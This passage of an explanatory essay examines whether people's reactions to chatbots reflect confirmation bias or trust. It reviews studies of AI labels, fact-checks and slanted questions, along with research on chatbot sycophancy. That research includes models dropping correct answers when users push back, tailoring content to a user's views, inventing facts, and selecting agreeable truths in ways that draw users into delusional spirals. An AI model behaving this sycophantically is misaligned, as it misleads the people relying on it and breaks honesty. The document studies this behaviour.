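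Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule described the averages better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. Under the simple rule, people who are already on the AI's side of 50% keep their estimate, and everyone else moves a little over halfway towards 50%. This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in people's updates, compared with 42% for the Bayesian one. However, the Bayesian rule fitted about a third of the participants better than a variant of the simple rule did.

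This is nearly the reverse of confirmation bias, since only disagreement changed people's beliefs. However, few people care whether a stranger is over 21. The wording may also have mattered. Someone who is already 70% sure learns nothing new from "More likely Over 21", whereas chatbots usually state their answers flatly. The log-odds test should therefore compare believers and doubters whose first beliefs are equally strong. Otherwise, a difference between moderate and extreme beliefs can look like a difference between agreement and disagreement.

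### The same answer under another label

Researchers can test whether people accept an answer because an AI gave it by keeping the answer the same and changing its stated source. In their main experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Participants gave an answer, saw a partner's answer, and could then change their own. Two of the four groups of 50 people were misinformed about who their partner was.

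| Who produced the partner's answers | Who participants thought it was | Changed their answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% |
| AI | Human | 16.8% |
| Humans | AI | 31.8% |
| Humans | Human | 11.3% |

On average, labelling answers as AI raised the rate of switching by about 18 percentage points, while answers that actually came from an AI raised it by about three. The table includes only disagreements, so people's preference for answers that match their own views can't explain the gap. The researchers recruited new people for the two mislabelled groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the label made a large difference whichever kind of partner produced the answers. The experiment is one of the clearest demonstrations that people's beliefs about the source affect what they accept.

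It is less clear that participants were responding to AI as such, because Glickman and Sharot told them that the algorithm had been trained to do the task, whereas the human partner was just another participant. People might have deferred equally to a human who had trained for it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared an "expert AI model" with a human policy expert, which is a more even comparison, and found that the AI label did not make the messages less persuasive. Kovach and colleagues plotted data from an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which the same advice carried either a human or an AI label, and found similar changes in belief under both.

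In other studies, the AI label makes people more suspicious. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) trusted comments labeled as human-written more than comments labeled as AI-written. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar effect. The effect of an AI label on trust therefore depends on what people think the AI is good at and whom they compare it with.

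A label can only affect people who notice it. In *Label Over Logic?*, 82% to 88% of participants correctly identified the source in four of the conditions. If the rest reacted as though there were no label, the measured effect would be somewhat smaller than the effect on people who had read the label.

Using real advisers doesn't solve these problems. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues found that language models persuaded students 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. But the humans and the models wrote their own arguments, so the models may have been more persuasive because their arguments were better. A test that compares AI with web pages also needs identical text under each label.

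Glickman and Sharot's experiment also shows that an AI can come to influence the first answers people give, before they see its response. The AI in their study had learned a bias from human data and exaggerated it, calling 65% of the arrays sad when only half were. Over the experiment, people's first answers shifted the same way, from 51% sad in the first block to 61% in the last. An AI that has already changed people's first answers will seem to agree with them more often, and researchers who treat those answers as independent of the AI will underestimate its influence.

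People are poor judges of how much an AI influences them, so an experiment has to measure what they do, not just ask whether they trusted the AI or whether it changed their minds. In the dot experiment, a biased algorithm made people more biased by about as much as an accurate one made them more accurate, but participants reported that the accurate one had influenced them more.

### Crossing the source with political belief

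Faces and dots are good for measuring trust, but people have little reason to defend an opinion about them. Confirmation bias is more likely to appear with political headlines.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines. Half were true, and half favoured each party. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. The other groups saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, could choose whether to open them, or saw fact-checks written by humans. Everyone who saw ChatGPT's verdict on a headline saw the same text, so the model couldn't adapt it to their politics.

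The model was an early version of ChatGPT that is now long out of date. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Participants who had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks scored 4.5 points lower than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

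The human fact-checks don't show that people trust humans more than ChatGPT. The human checks included clear verdicts and comments on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT was often unsure. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the human data a year later and didn't tell those participants that humans had written the checks.

ChatGPT's mistakes misled people. Belief in a true headline fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT labeled it false, and belief in a false headline rose by about nine points when ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer.

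Without a fact-check, participants were about seven points less likely to believe a headline that didn't suit their party. But the researchers found no evidence that political agreement changed how ChatGPT's fact-checks affected discernment. Their estimates imply that when ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline false, belief fell by about 17 points if the headline suited the participant's party and by about nine points if it didn't. Under confirmation bias, the drop should be smaller for headlines that suit the participant's party, because people should resist a verdict against their own side. However, this comparison involves only four headlines, and the difference could be chance.

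This doesn't show that confirmation bias had no influence. Detecting a difference in an effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect in the whole sample, so studies often miss such differences. General attitudes to AI didn't detectably change the effect on discernment either, yet few people would conclude that trust is irrelevant.

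Participants who could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks were 29 points more likely to believe a headline when they opened a fact-check that correctly called it false than when they left it closed. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that these participants had already formed an opinion and wanted to confirm it or to catch the AI in a mistake. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't record opinions before people opened the fact-checks. People may just have been more inclined to check headlines they found believable.

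*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) found a clearer role for politics. ChatGPT's labels, which ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate", had a very large effect on how accurate people thought a headline was. The reported statistics imply that the labels accounted for about 33% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. The interaction between the label and whether the headline suited the reader's politics accounted for about 1.4%. So political agreement changed how people reacted to the labels, but this effect was much smaller than that of the labels themselves.

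Even that small interaction is hard to interpret. Ratings of headlines that suited the reader fell sharply when ChatGPT labelled them inaccurate, which we wouldn't expect if people were protecting their beliefs. But readers started out believing those headlines, so the ratings may have had more room to fall. Comparing log-odds before and after the label would help settle this.

In the human data from *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), seeing AI feedback explained only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings, and the interaction between feedback and political affiliation explained about 0.2%. The study compared people who saw any feedback with people who saw none, so the effects of favourable and unfavourable feedback may have partly cancelled out. The interaction with affiliation also doesn't measure whether people responded differently to feedback they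 agreed with. Liberals might trust AI more than conservatives do, for example, and still treat welcome and unwelcome verdicts alike.

Another approach is to change trust and see whether persuasion changes with it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) did this with conversations about economic misconceptions, and found that a model was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Before the conversation, the study measured each participant's agreement with the misconception and trust in AI. Spearing and colleagues, by contrast, lowered people's general trust in AI without reducing the influence of specific pieces of misinformation. Perhaps distrust protects people mainly when they have a reason to apply it to the subject being discussed.

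### When agreement is a reason to trust

In all these designs, reasonable changes in trust over several answers can look just like confirmation bias. As the first section showed, even unbiased people can reasonably come to trust a source more when it agrees with what they already believe.

In a hypothetical case, two users hold opposite views on three separate questions, each with 80% confidence. Both begin by thinking there is an 80% chance that a chatbot is always right and a 20% chance that it is guessing. The chatbot then sides with the first user on all three questions. Her confidence that it is always right rises to 94%, while his falls to 20%. If the chatbot then makes a claim about which both are undecided, she will end up 97% sure that the claim is true and he will end up 60% sure. On the log-odds scale, she moves more than eight times as far as he does. A researcher who tested them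 only on this last claim, and knew that it suited her politics and not his, would report severe confirmation bias, even though both users followed Bayes' rule exactly.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that people's other beliefs can have a similar effect. Two people may see the same evidence, reason correctly, and become surer of opposite conclusions. For instance, someone who thinks drug companies suppress cheap cures expects official sources to deny that a cheap cure works, so a denial gives him little reason to doubt the cure. In an experiment by Jern and colleagues, people tended to change their beliefs in the directions this kind of analysis predicts. The results of Lord, Ross and Lepper's capital punishment study may therefore be partly due to different background beliefs as well as biased weighing of the evidence.

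If researchers assume no limits on what participants might believe about a source, the Bayesian explanation is almost impossible to refute. Kovach and colleagues point out that for any change in opinion, some set of beliefs about the AI's reliability would justify it, unless the person started out completely certain.

One way to avoid this problem is to test the first message from an unfamiliar source. In the example above, the two users had the same estimate of the chatbot's reliability before it said anything, so its first answer would have shifted their beliefs by the same amount on the log-odds scale, even though it made one user trust it more and the other less. Their reactions differ only from the second answer onwards. Most people already have views about well-known chatbots, so a fictional assistant is more suitable for this test than ChatGPT.

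A second solution uses a property of Bayesian reasoning that *Rational Polarization* discusses. On the standard assumptions, your current opinion has to equal the average of the opinions you expect to hold later. You can expect new evidence to change your opinion, but not in a particular direction. This holds whatever you think of the source.

The believer from the first section, who gives the antibiotics claim an 80% chance and trusts the chatbot at 90%, should expect it to say yes 74% of the time. If she is unbiased, her belief rises to 97% after a yes and falls to 31% after a no, and the average, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, is still 80%. If she discounts contrary advice as steeply as in that section, her belief falls only to 67% after a no, and the average rises to about 90%. Researchers could run this test by asking people beforehand how likely they think each answer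 is and then assigning the answers at random. But *Rational Polarization* itself rejects the standard assumptions and argues that predictable polarisation can be rational, so people who fail the test aren't standard Bayesians but may still be reasonable.

The most practical solution is to ask people how reliable they think the source is. Suppose a message supporting a claim raises a doubter's confidence in it from 30% to 35%. She is responding as if the source were right about 56% of the time. If she rated its reliability at 56% beforehand, her trust in the source fully explains the change. If she rated it at 70%, she gave the message less weight than her own rating implies. The question has to come before the message because people who dislike an answer may lower their opinion of its source.

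Feedback on accuracy helps because it lets people judge the source without relying on their own beliefs. This may explain Jones and colleagues' results. Without feedback, a student who judged the model by how often it agreed with him would have rated the helpful and unhelpful versions equally, because both agreed with him on two questions out of four. Students did follow the two versions about equally often. With feedback, students rated how likely they would be to follow the advice in real life at 4.1 out of 7 for the helpful version and 2.5 for the unhelpful one.

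In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues also separated trust in the source from the persuasiveness of its arguments. This time the final question was one the student had answered correctly and very confidently, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint with its answer. The table shows how many students who received feedback gave up their correct answer.

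| Form of the advice | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| One-line hint | 25% | 6% |
| Conversation | 67% | 21% |

The columns differ because of trust, since the students had seen the model be right or wrong four times. What the model said in conversation accounts for the difference between the rows. Across all students, including those without feedback, a conversation roughly quadrupled the odds of persuading someone.

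Neither trust nor confirmation bias easily explains the 21% of students who switched to the answer of a model with an unhelpful record. They had just watched it give four wrong answers out of four. By Laplace's rule of succession, they should have put the chance that its next answer was right at about one in six. Since there were only two possible answers, its advice was a good reason to choose the other one, which they had believed at first.

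## What happens when the question already contains the false belief?

In the experiments that best separate trust from confirmation bias, researchers decided what the AI would answer. Ordinary users have some influence over the answer because they write the question. Suppose the believer from the first section, who is 80% sure that antibiotics shorten colds, asks a chatbot, "How do antibiotics shorten a cold?" She is assuming what she ought to check. The chatbot may correct her, or it may claim that antibiotics kill the germs so that the body recovers sooner. If it makes that claim, she will probably feel that a well-informed source has backed her up.

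When a user builds a false belief into her question, the wording is her own confirmation bias, in the form of a biased search. A model that accepts the premise is being sycophantic if it is fitting its answer to the view her wording implies, but a model that simply answers whatever question it gets would produce the same text.

She then reads the explanation as independent support, which may be a mistake about the source rather than a bias towards her own view. Suppose the chatbot explains every true claim it is asked about, and corrects false ones 70% of the time. An explanation is then about 3.3 times (1/0.3) as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it should raise her belief from 80% to 93%. If she treats it like a "yes" to a neutral question from a source that is right 90% of the time, her belief rises to 97%. If the chatbot never corrected a premise, its explanation would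 provide no evidence, and her belief should stay at 80%.

### How the belief gets into the question

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people, mostly on ordinary web search. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs about six subjects, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way or the other, and these tended to lean towards what the person already believed.

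The tendency was weak. The correlation between belief and wording ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, and was 0.34 among another 713 people who each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Even at 0.34, beliefs accounted for only about 12% of the variation in wording. Most people in the first study wrote a neutral search term.

Few of the slanted searches seem to have been deliberate. In the studies that asked, between 5% and 11% of participants said they had chosen their words to confirm a belief, and excluding those participants hardly changed the results. People may not know or admit their motives. Still, someone who suspects that coffee is harmful and searches for "coffee health risks" may simply be running a positive test, which means checking an idea by looking for evidence that supports it.

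People may ask more slanted questions in a conversation than in a search box. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao compared conventional web search with conversational search using a language model. Participants made more biased queries in conversational search, and a model that reinforced their opinions increased the bias. The models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. But it suggests that a model that agrees with users can affect what they ask next, so the user's and the model's contributions to the bias are not independent.

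### What a slanted question does to the user's belief

To test the effect of wording, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, people's beliefs differed in the direction of their phrase on all six subjects, by between 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. Existing beliefs can't explain these differences, because the phrases were assigned at random. The phrases alone don't seem to explain them either. When 251 people saw identical results under different phrases about caffeine, their beliefs did not detectably differ.

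ChatGPT's replies had a similar effect in another study, in which 774 people read GPT-3.5's reply to one of the opposite phrases. On gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, the two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the replies also acknowledged the other side. The effect was smaller than Google's for nuclear energy and larger for crime rates, so the results don't clearly show whether a chatbot is better or worse than a search engine in this respect.

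This can happen even when the model makes no errors. A reply about the health benefits of caffeine can be entirely accurate and still leave the reader with a one-sided view.

The slant makes much less difference when people use their own words. Leung and Urminsky measured 751 people's beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. Half used their own search term, and the others searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own terms, people who started one point higher on the belief scale finished 0.64 points higher, compared with 0.55 points among those who used the broad term. The direction of people's own terms accounted for about 0.045 of the 0.64, or 7%. Most of the link between earlier and later beliefs came from people continuing to believe roughly what they had believed before.

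Small differences can still affect behaviour. In a laboratory study, 346 Dutch students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Fifty-two percent of those who had read about benefits chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

### How often models go along with a false claim

A model can accept a falsehood without any pressure from the user. QOSHE's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026), a reposted article by a researcher, reports that he asked ChatGPT about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in the film *Good Will Hunting*. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT confidently made one up. The researcher didn't believe the scene existed, so the answer looks more like a hallucination prompted by the question than flattery of a false belief.

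*Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* (2026) tested five families of open models, including Qwen and Llama, and found the same tendency to reinforce a premise in the user's question. It calls this the model's own "confirmation bias", an unfortunate label because it makes it easy to blame the user's psychology for something the model did. The models also changed their conclusions depending on whether the question was framed positively or negatively. Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues likewise found in *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models* (2025) that the framing of a prompt systematically changes how models correct misinformation.

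The belief can also come from information the chatbot has about the user. The campaign group Global Witness tested chatbots on climate questions using two invented users, one of whom held anti-science views. According to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025), Grok gave that user climate denial content. Common Dreams (2025) reports that ChatGPT also shared some misleading claims but added a warning when it recommended climate sceptics, and that Meta AI made similar recommendations to both users. Chatbots therefore do not always adapt their answers to a user's beliefs, even when they have that information.

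Other tests start with a correct answer and check whether the model abandons it. One of the best known is *SycEval* (2025), a Stanford study of ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models*, from the United Nations University (UNU), summarises it for general readers. The researchers disputed the models' answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed their answers in 58% of cases. They replaced a wrong answer with a right one in 44% of all cases, and a right answer with a wrong one in about 15%. These models are now old, so the figures are a baseline rather than a guide to current products.

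The split is a reason not to treat every changed answer as a fault. A knowledgeable user's objection is evidence, so a chatbot should express less confidence afterward, even when it has good reason to keep its answer.

Rodriguez, Slepian and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether chatbots affirm a false statement when a user keeps repeating it. According to Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, they wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and the other five in fewer than 1.5%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest at 0.08%. The study came out in 2026, but all seven models are older.

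These rates slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers also counted responses that rejected the statement but introduced another significant falsehood. A second experiment used 33 increasingly forceful prompts, from mild disagreement to insults. DeepSeek-R1 seemed the easiest to persuade, but the University of Arizona's own account attributes this mostly to sarcastic replies that nobody could interpret reliably.

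The newest figures come from *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which UNESCO and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly, according to Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026). The researchers also disputed correct answers from 15 of the models. They applied three kinds of pressure, according to Illingworth's *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026): plain disagreement, a false claim to be an expert, and arguments from made-up evidence.

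Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points in all 15 models when their answers about climate change were challenged, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026). About 80% of the reversals came at the first objection. IBTimes UK's headline, *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026), presumably means that every model abandoned some correct answers, not that any correct answer will change if the user keeps objecting, since a drop of 35 points from around 90% would leave a model right more than half the time.

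The UNESCO report doesn't give separate results for each model in this test, so Illingworth tried ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini himself. He held 27 conversations, using three false climate claims and the same three kinds of pressure. Only ChatGPT gave in to the pressure, when it stopped telling him he was wrong after he said he was a scientist. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but the results suggest that some popular products may do better than the UNESCO figures imply.

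### Why sustained pressure gives different rates

| Test | What the user did | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SycEval* | Disputed answers in mathematics and medicine | Cases in which a right answer became wrong | 15% |
| Arizona study, in Hedrih | Repeated a false statement 50 times | Responses that affirmed it | 0.08–12.3% |
| UNESCO and UCL, in InternetUA | Disputed correct climate answers | Fall in accuracy | 31–35 points |

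The figures in the table count different things, and the choice of what to count changes the result even for a single model. GPT-3.5 affirmed three of the 100 false statements on the first prompt and 18 on the 50th. Depending on the measure, it accepted 3%, 12.3% or 18% of the false statements. A test with single questions would have found only the 3% rate.

Counting responses can also make a failure look rarer than it is. Claude's 0.08% failure rate was four responses out of 5,000. If those came from four different statements, Claude accepted 4% of the false statements at some point in the conversation.

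At every turn, the model received the whole conversation so far, including the user's earlier repetitions and any agreement of its own. GPT-3.5's drift from three to 18 is good evidence that this matters, because the statements were the same throughout. The researchers also took responses in which a model had affirmed a falsehood and gave them back to the same model in a new conversation. Four of the seven models corrected every one, though Claude corrected none of its four. This is weaker evidence about the effect of the conversation, because a model that makes a mistake once in 100 tries will usually get the answer right on the next try, whether or not the conversation is new.

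The kind of pressure may matter more than its length. Repeating "All fungi are plants" gives the model no new reason to agree, but a user who claims to be a scientist and cites a study gives it one, even if the credentials and the study are fake. If we take the fall in the UNESCO test as 33 points, about 26 came from the first objection and only seven from all the later ones, so the model doesn't seem to have given way gradually. Part of the fall may also be unrelated to pressure, because a test that starts with correct answers can record only changes for the worse. Asking the same questions again without objecting would show how large that part is.

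Subject matter also affects how often chatbots affirm a false belief. In the Arizona study, obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations, so the models were about 1.4 times as likely to affirm an obscure falsehood as a familiar one. Chatbots are probably less reliable at rejecting falsehoods about technical climate evidence than familiar ones, such as the claim that cheese is green.

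Some models in the Arizona study switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. This inconsistency leaves room for confirmation bias, because a user who wants agreement can keep asking until she gets it and then stop. If a model agrees with a falsehood 12% of the time, and each attempt is independent, a user who asks up to five times has a 47% chance of getting it to agree.

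### Broader answers

Leung and Urminsky tried several ways to correct for slanted questions. Asking people to search a second time did not weaken the link between their earlier and final beliefs, although that study had only 130 participants. Asking them beforehand to consider what the opposite search would have shown worked better. The gap between people who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks fell from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale.

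Guidance on how to prompt an AI has had less success so far. In *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues studied people who reasoned through a problem with an AI over repeated exchanges. Confirmation bias in their overall beliefs stayed strong, and neither the AI nor the guidance significantly changed it. These results are preliminary. They don't suggest that the AI made people more biased, but a non-significant result can't rule that out.

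It may be easier to change a chatbot's answers than to change its users. In one of Leung and Urminsky's last studies, 793 people each wrote a question about how age affects mental abilities and put it to a chatbot built on ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed one version to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and another to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer ended up with a more positive view of ageing and thinking, averaging 3.98 compared with 3.40 for the other group. Both groups found their answers equally useful and relevant.

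The study randomly assigned real users, so the answers clearly changed what people believed, but it doesn't show that those beliefs became more accurate. It also measured beliefs only after the answer, so we can't tell whether people with the firmest views changed their beliefs as much as everyone else. Leung and Urminsky expect broader results to have less effect on politically polarised subjects.

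A balanced answer is also wrong when the question rests on a plain falsehood. Caffeine has both benefits and risks, but there is no good case for taking antibiotics for a cold, and a chatbot that invents one for balance would leave people who doubted the drugs worse off. In such cases, the chatbot should say that the premise is false. Another option is to rewrite the question before answering it. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", though it didn't do this consistently. They still found the narrow search effect when people used Bing to look up caffeine.

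### Whether the user's belief changes

The Arizona, UNESCO and Global Witness studies measure how often a model would fail to correct a false claim, but they don't show whether anyone came to believe it. The "user" in the Arizona study was software, the people who ran the UNESCO test knew the right answers, and Global Witness's users were invented. A model's failure to correct someone is only one part of how a person ends up misinformed.

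The pressure tests also represent a user who already holds the false belief firmly enough to argue for it. When the model changes its answer under pressure, that user loses a correction. Suppose the believer in antibiotics is 80% sure that they help, and a chatbot she trusts at 90% first tells her that they don't. Her belief should fall to 31%. She objects, and the chatbot reverses its answer. If she realises that her objection caused the change, she should stay near 31%. If she counts the new answer as equally good evidence for the other side, the two answers cancel and she returns to 80%. If she forgets the first answer and counts only the second, she reaches 97%. The model behaves identically in all three cases. She may also conclude that a chatbot so easily persuaded isn't worth consulting.

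Showing an effect on users requires measuring their beliefs, as Costello and colleagues did with the conspiracy theories. But they instructed models to argue for a theory with people who were unsure of it, which is different from a model going along with a believer's question. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the conspiracies. When other models did persuade people, a later correction was able to reverse the effect.

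## Can a feedback loop mislead a user who has no confirmation bias?

A model that goes along with one false premise does limited damage. But a user who accepts the answer may ask her next question with more confidence, and the model may go along again. In this feedback loop, her belief shapes the model's answer, which then shapes her belief. Researchers call the result a delusional spiral when her confidence in a false belief keeps rising over a conversation.

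Two mathematical analyses from February 2026 show that a user without confirmation bias can also fall into such a spiral. Someone in this situation appears to have the bias, because everything she hears seems to make her surer of what she already thinks.

### How a perfect reasoner goes wrong

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes a simple model of a chatbot conversation that researchers at MIT and the University of Washington built. The simulated user follows Bayes' rule exactly and gives evidence the same weight whether it supports or contradicts her view. She starts undecided, at 50%, about whether vaccines are dangerous or safe. In the simulated world, they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

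1. The user states a view. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot draws two facts from the world. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot replies with one fact. An impartial bot picks one of the two at random. A sycophantic bot gives whichever reply most strengthens the view the user has just stated, and it may invent a fact to do so.
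4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the bot is impartial.

Suppose a user says she has doubts about the flu shot. That day, the bot has two facts it could mention. A new study found no link between vaccines and autism, and one child had a severe allergic reaction. An impartial bot is equally likely to mention either fact. A sycophantic bot mentions the allergic reaction, or falsely claims that the study found a link.

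A fact that suggests danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each reply that suggests danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each reply that suggests safety divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. When the replies suggesting danger are one ahead, she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, and when they are four ahead, she is 84% sure. When they are 12 ahead, as in a 56 to 44 split over 100 rounds, her odds are 1.5 to the power 12, or about 130 to 1, which makes her 99.2% sure.

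The researchers called a spiral catastrophic if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The sycophancy rate is the chance that the bot flatters the user in any given round.

An impartial bot suggests danger in 40% of rounds, whatever the user thinks, so later replies tend to correct a run of misleading ones. The chance that misleading replies will ever outnumber accurate ones by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends. A bot that always flatters suggests danger as often as the user does, which is half of the time at first but 84% of the time once she is 84% sure of it. A run of misleading replies therefore tends to continue. With this bot, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, while the others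 were heading towards the truth for equally bad reasons. Even when the bot flattered in only 10% of rounds, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

The user doesn't need to trust the bot very much for this to happen. In the formula from the first section, multiplying the odds by 1.5 means treating a reply as 60% likely to be right. For a bot that always flatters, the figure should be 50%, because its replies carry no information about vaccines. Overestimating by ten points does little harm in a single round, but she makes the same mistake in every round.

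The user's only mistake is thinking that the bot chose its evidence at random. She correctly judges how much a randomly chosen fact should change her belief. Her trust in the bot is misplaced, but she doesn't show confirmation bias, because she would have changed her belief just as much if the evidence had supported the opposite view.

### Random errors, convenient inventions and selected truths

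A bot that invents facts can mislead people without flattering them, so the simulations included one that sometimes replied at random, regardless of the user's view. That bot also caused spirals, but the sycophantic bot caused significantly more at every rate above zero. For a bot that always replies at random, the chance of a 12-reply lead for the false claim within 100 rounds is about 23%, less than half the chance for one that always flatters. Random errors can push a user towards a falsehood, but they don't become more frequent as she starts to believe it.

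The researchers then tested the opposite combination, a bot that flatters but never lies. It draws two facts and can only choose which one to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot reports a fact that supports her whenever it has drawn one, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial bot would give her a supporting fact only 40% of the time. The bot's selection therefore makes vaccines look more dangerous than they are, although every reply is true.

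The table shows the probability that the user ever becomes 99% sure of the false claim if the conversation can continue indefinitely. These figures follow from the model's rules. The simulated rates are lower because the simulated conversations stopped after 100 rounds.

| What the bot does when it isn't impartial | In 10% of rounds | In 50% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replies at random | 1.3% | 9% |
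| Selects a true fact that agrees with the user, if there is one | 1.3% | 6% |
| Agrees with the user, inventing a fact if necessary | 3.3% | 31% |

Truthfulness greatly reduces the risk, but a truthful bot that selected agreeable facts in every round would still eventually mislead about 15% of users, compared with 0.8% for an impartial bot. In the simulations, too, the truthful bot caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one, even at a sycophancy rate of 10%.

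This kind of error is harder to catch than a hallucination. A user who looked up the allergic reaction would find that it happened, and might trust the bot more as a result. To protect herself, she would have to look for what the bot had left out, such as the study that found no link.

The model also has a tipping point. Suppose the user is already almost certain of the falsehood. If the bot flatters her in fewer than about 17% of rounds, most of its replies will still point towards the truth, and she will probably recover. Above that rate, most replies support her belief and sustain it. For the truthful bot, the tipping point is higher, at about 42%, because it often has no fact that supports her belief.

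A later model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), likewise finds a threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback strengthens whatever the user first thought, but it also finds that strong enough authentic evidence from outside can reverse the belief. The vaccine example suggests how strong that evidence might need to be. If a user is 12 misleading replies ahead and then hears from an independent source she trusts at 90%, she is still 94% sure of the falsehood. A second such source brings her down to 62%, and a third to 15%. If she then goes back to a bot that flatters in 80% of rounds and invents facts, its replies will tend to push her towards the falsehood whenever she is more than about 53% sure of it. Two sources would therefore probably not be enough, but a third would probably have a lasting effect.

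### Users who know that the bot may flatter them

An obvious remedy is to tell users about sycophancy. The researchers modelled an informed user who knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but not how often this bot is sycophantic. She first treats every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then revises her estimate of the rate along with her belief about vaccines.

As the first section showed, when a chatbot sometimes echoes its user, its agreement is weaker evidence than its disagreement. If she realizes that the chatbot flatters her half of the time, inventing facts where necessary, its agreement should multiply her odds by only about 1.14, while its disagreement should divide them by 1.5. She therefore gives more weight to contrary replies than to agreeable ones, which is the reverse of confirmation bias.

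This knowledge made catastrophic spirals much rarer. Their rate stayed below about 1.5% for informed users, compared with up to 50% for naive ones. The rate for informed users was still significantly above the impartial baseline when the bot flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds, which was often enough to mislead them but too rarely for them to notice. It declined from 60% upwards, because informed users soon detect the flattery when a bot agrees with nearly everything.

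Combining the two remedies did not eliminate the risk. When an informed user talked to a truthful bot, the rate was above the baseline at every sycophancy rate from 20% up. For informed users, the truthful bot was more harmful than the ones that invented facts. The researchers suspect that selecting facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing them. The model's results support this because, when a user states the false view, a truthful bot with a sycophancy rate of 100% still contradicts them 36% of the time, which makes it look fairly independent.

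Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, explain how one person can mislead another who knows exactly what the first is doing. In their example, a prosecutor can decide how to investigate but must report the result honestly. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

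The judge's beliefs are still right on average. She puts the chance of guilt at 50% in six cases out of ten and at zero in the other four, which averages 30%. Bayes' rule guarantees only this average, so someone can still influence how often her belief reaches a particular threshold.

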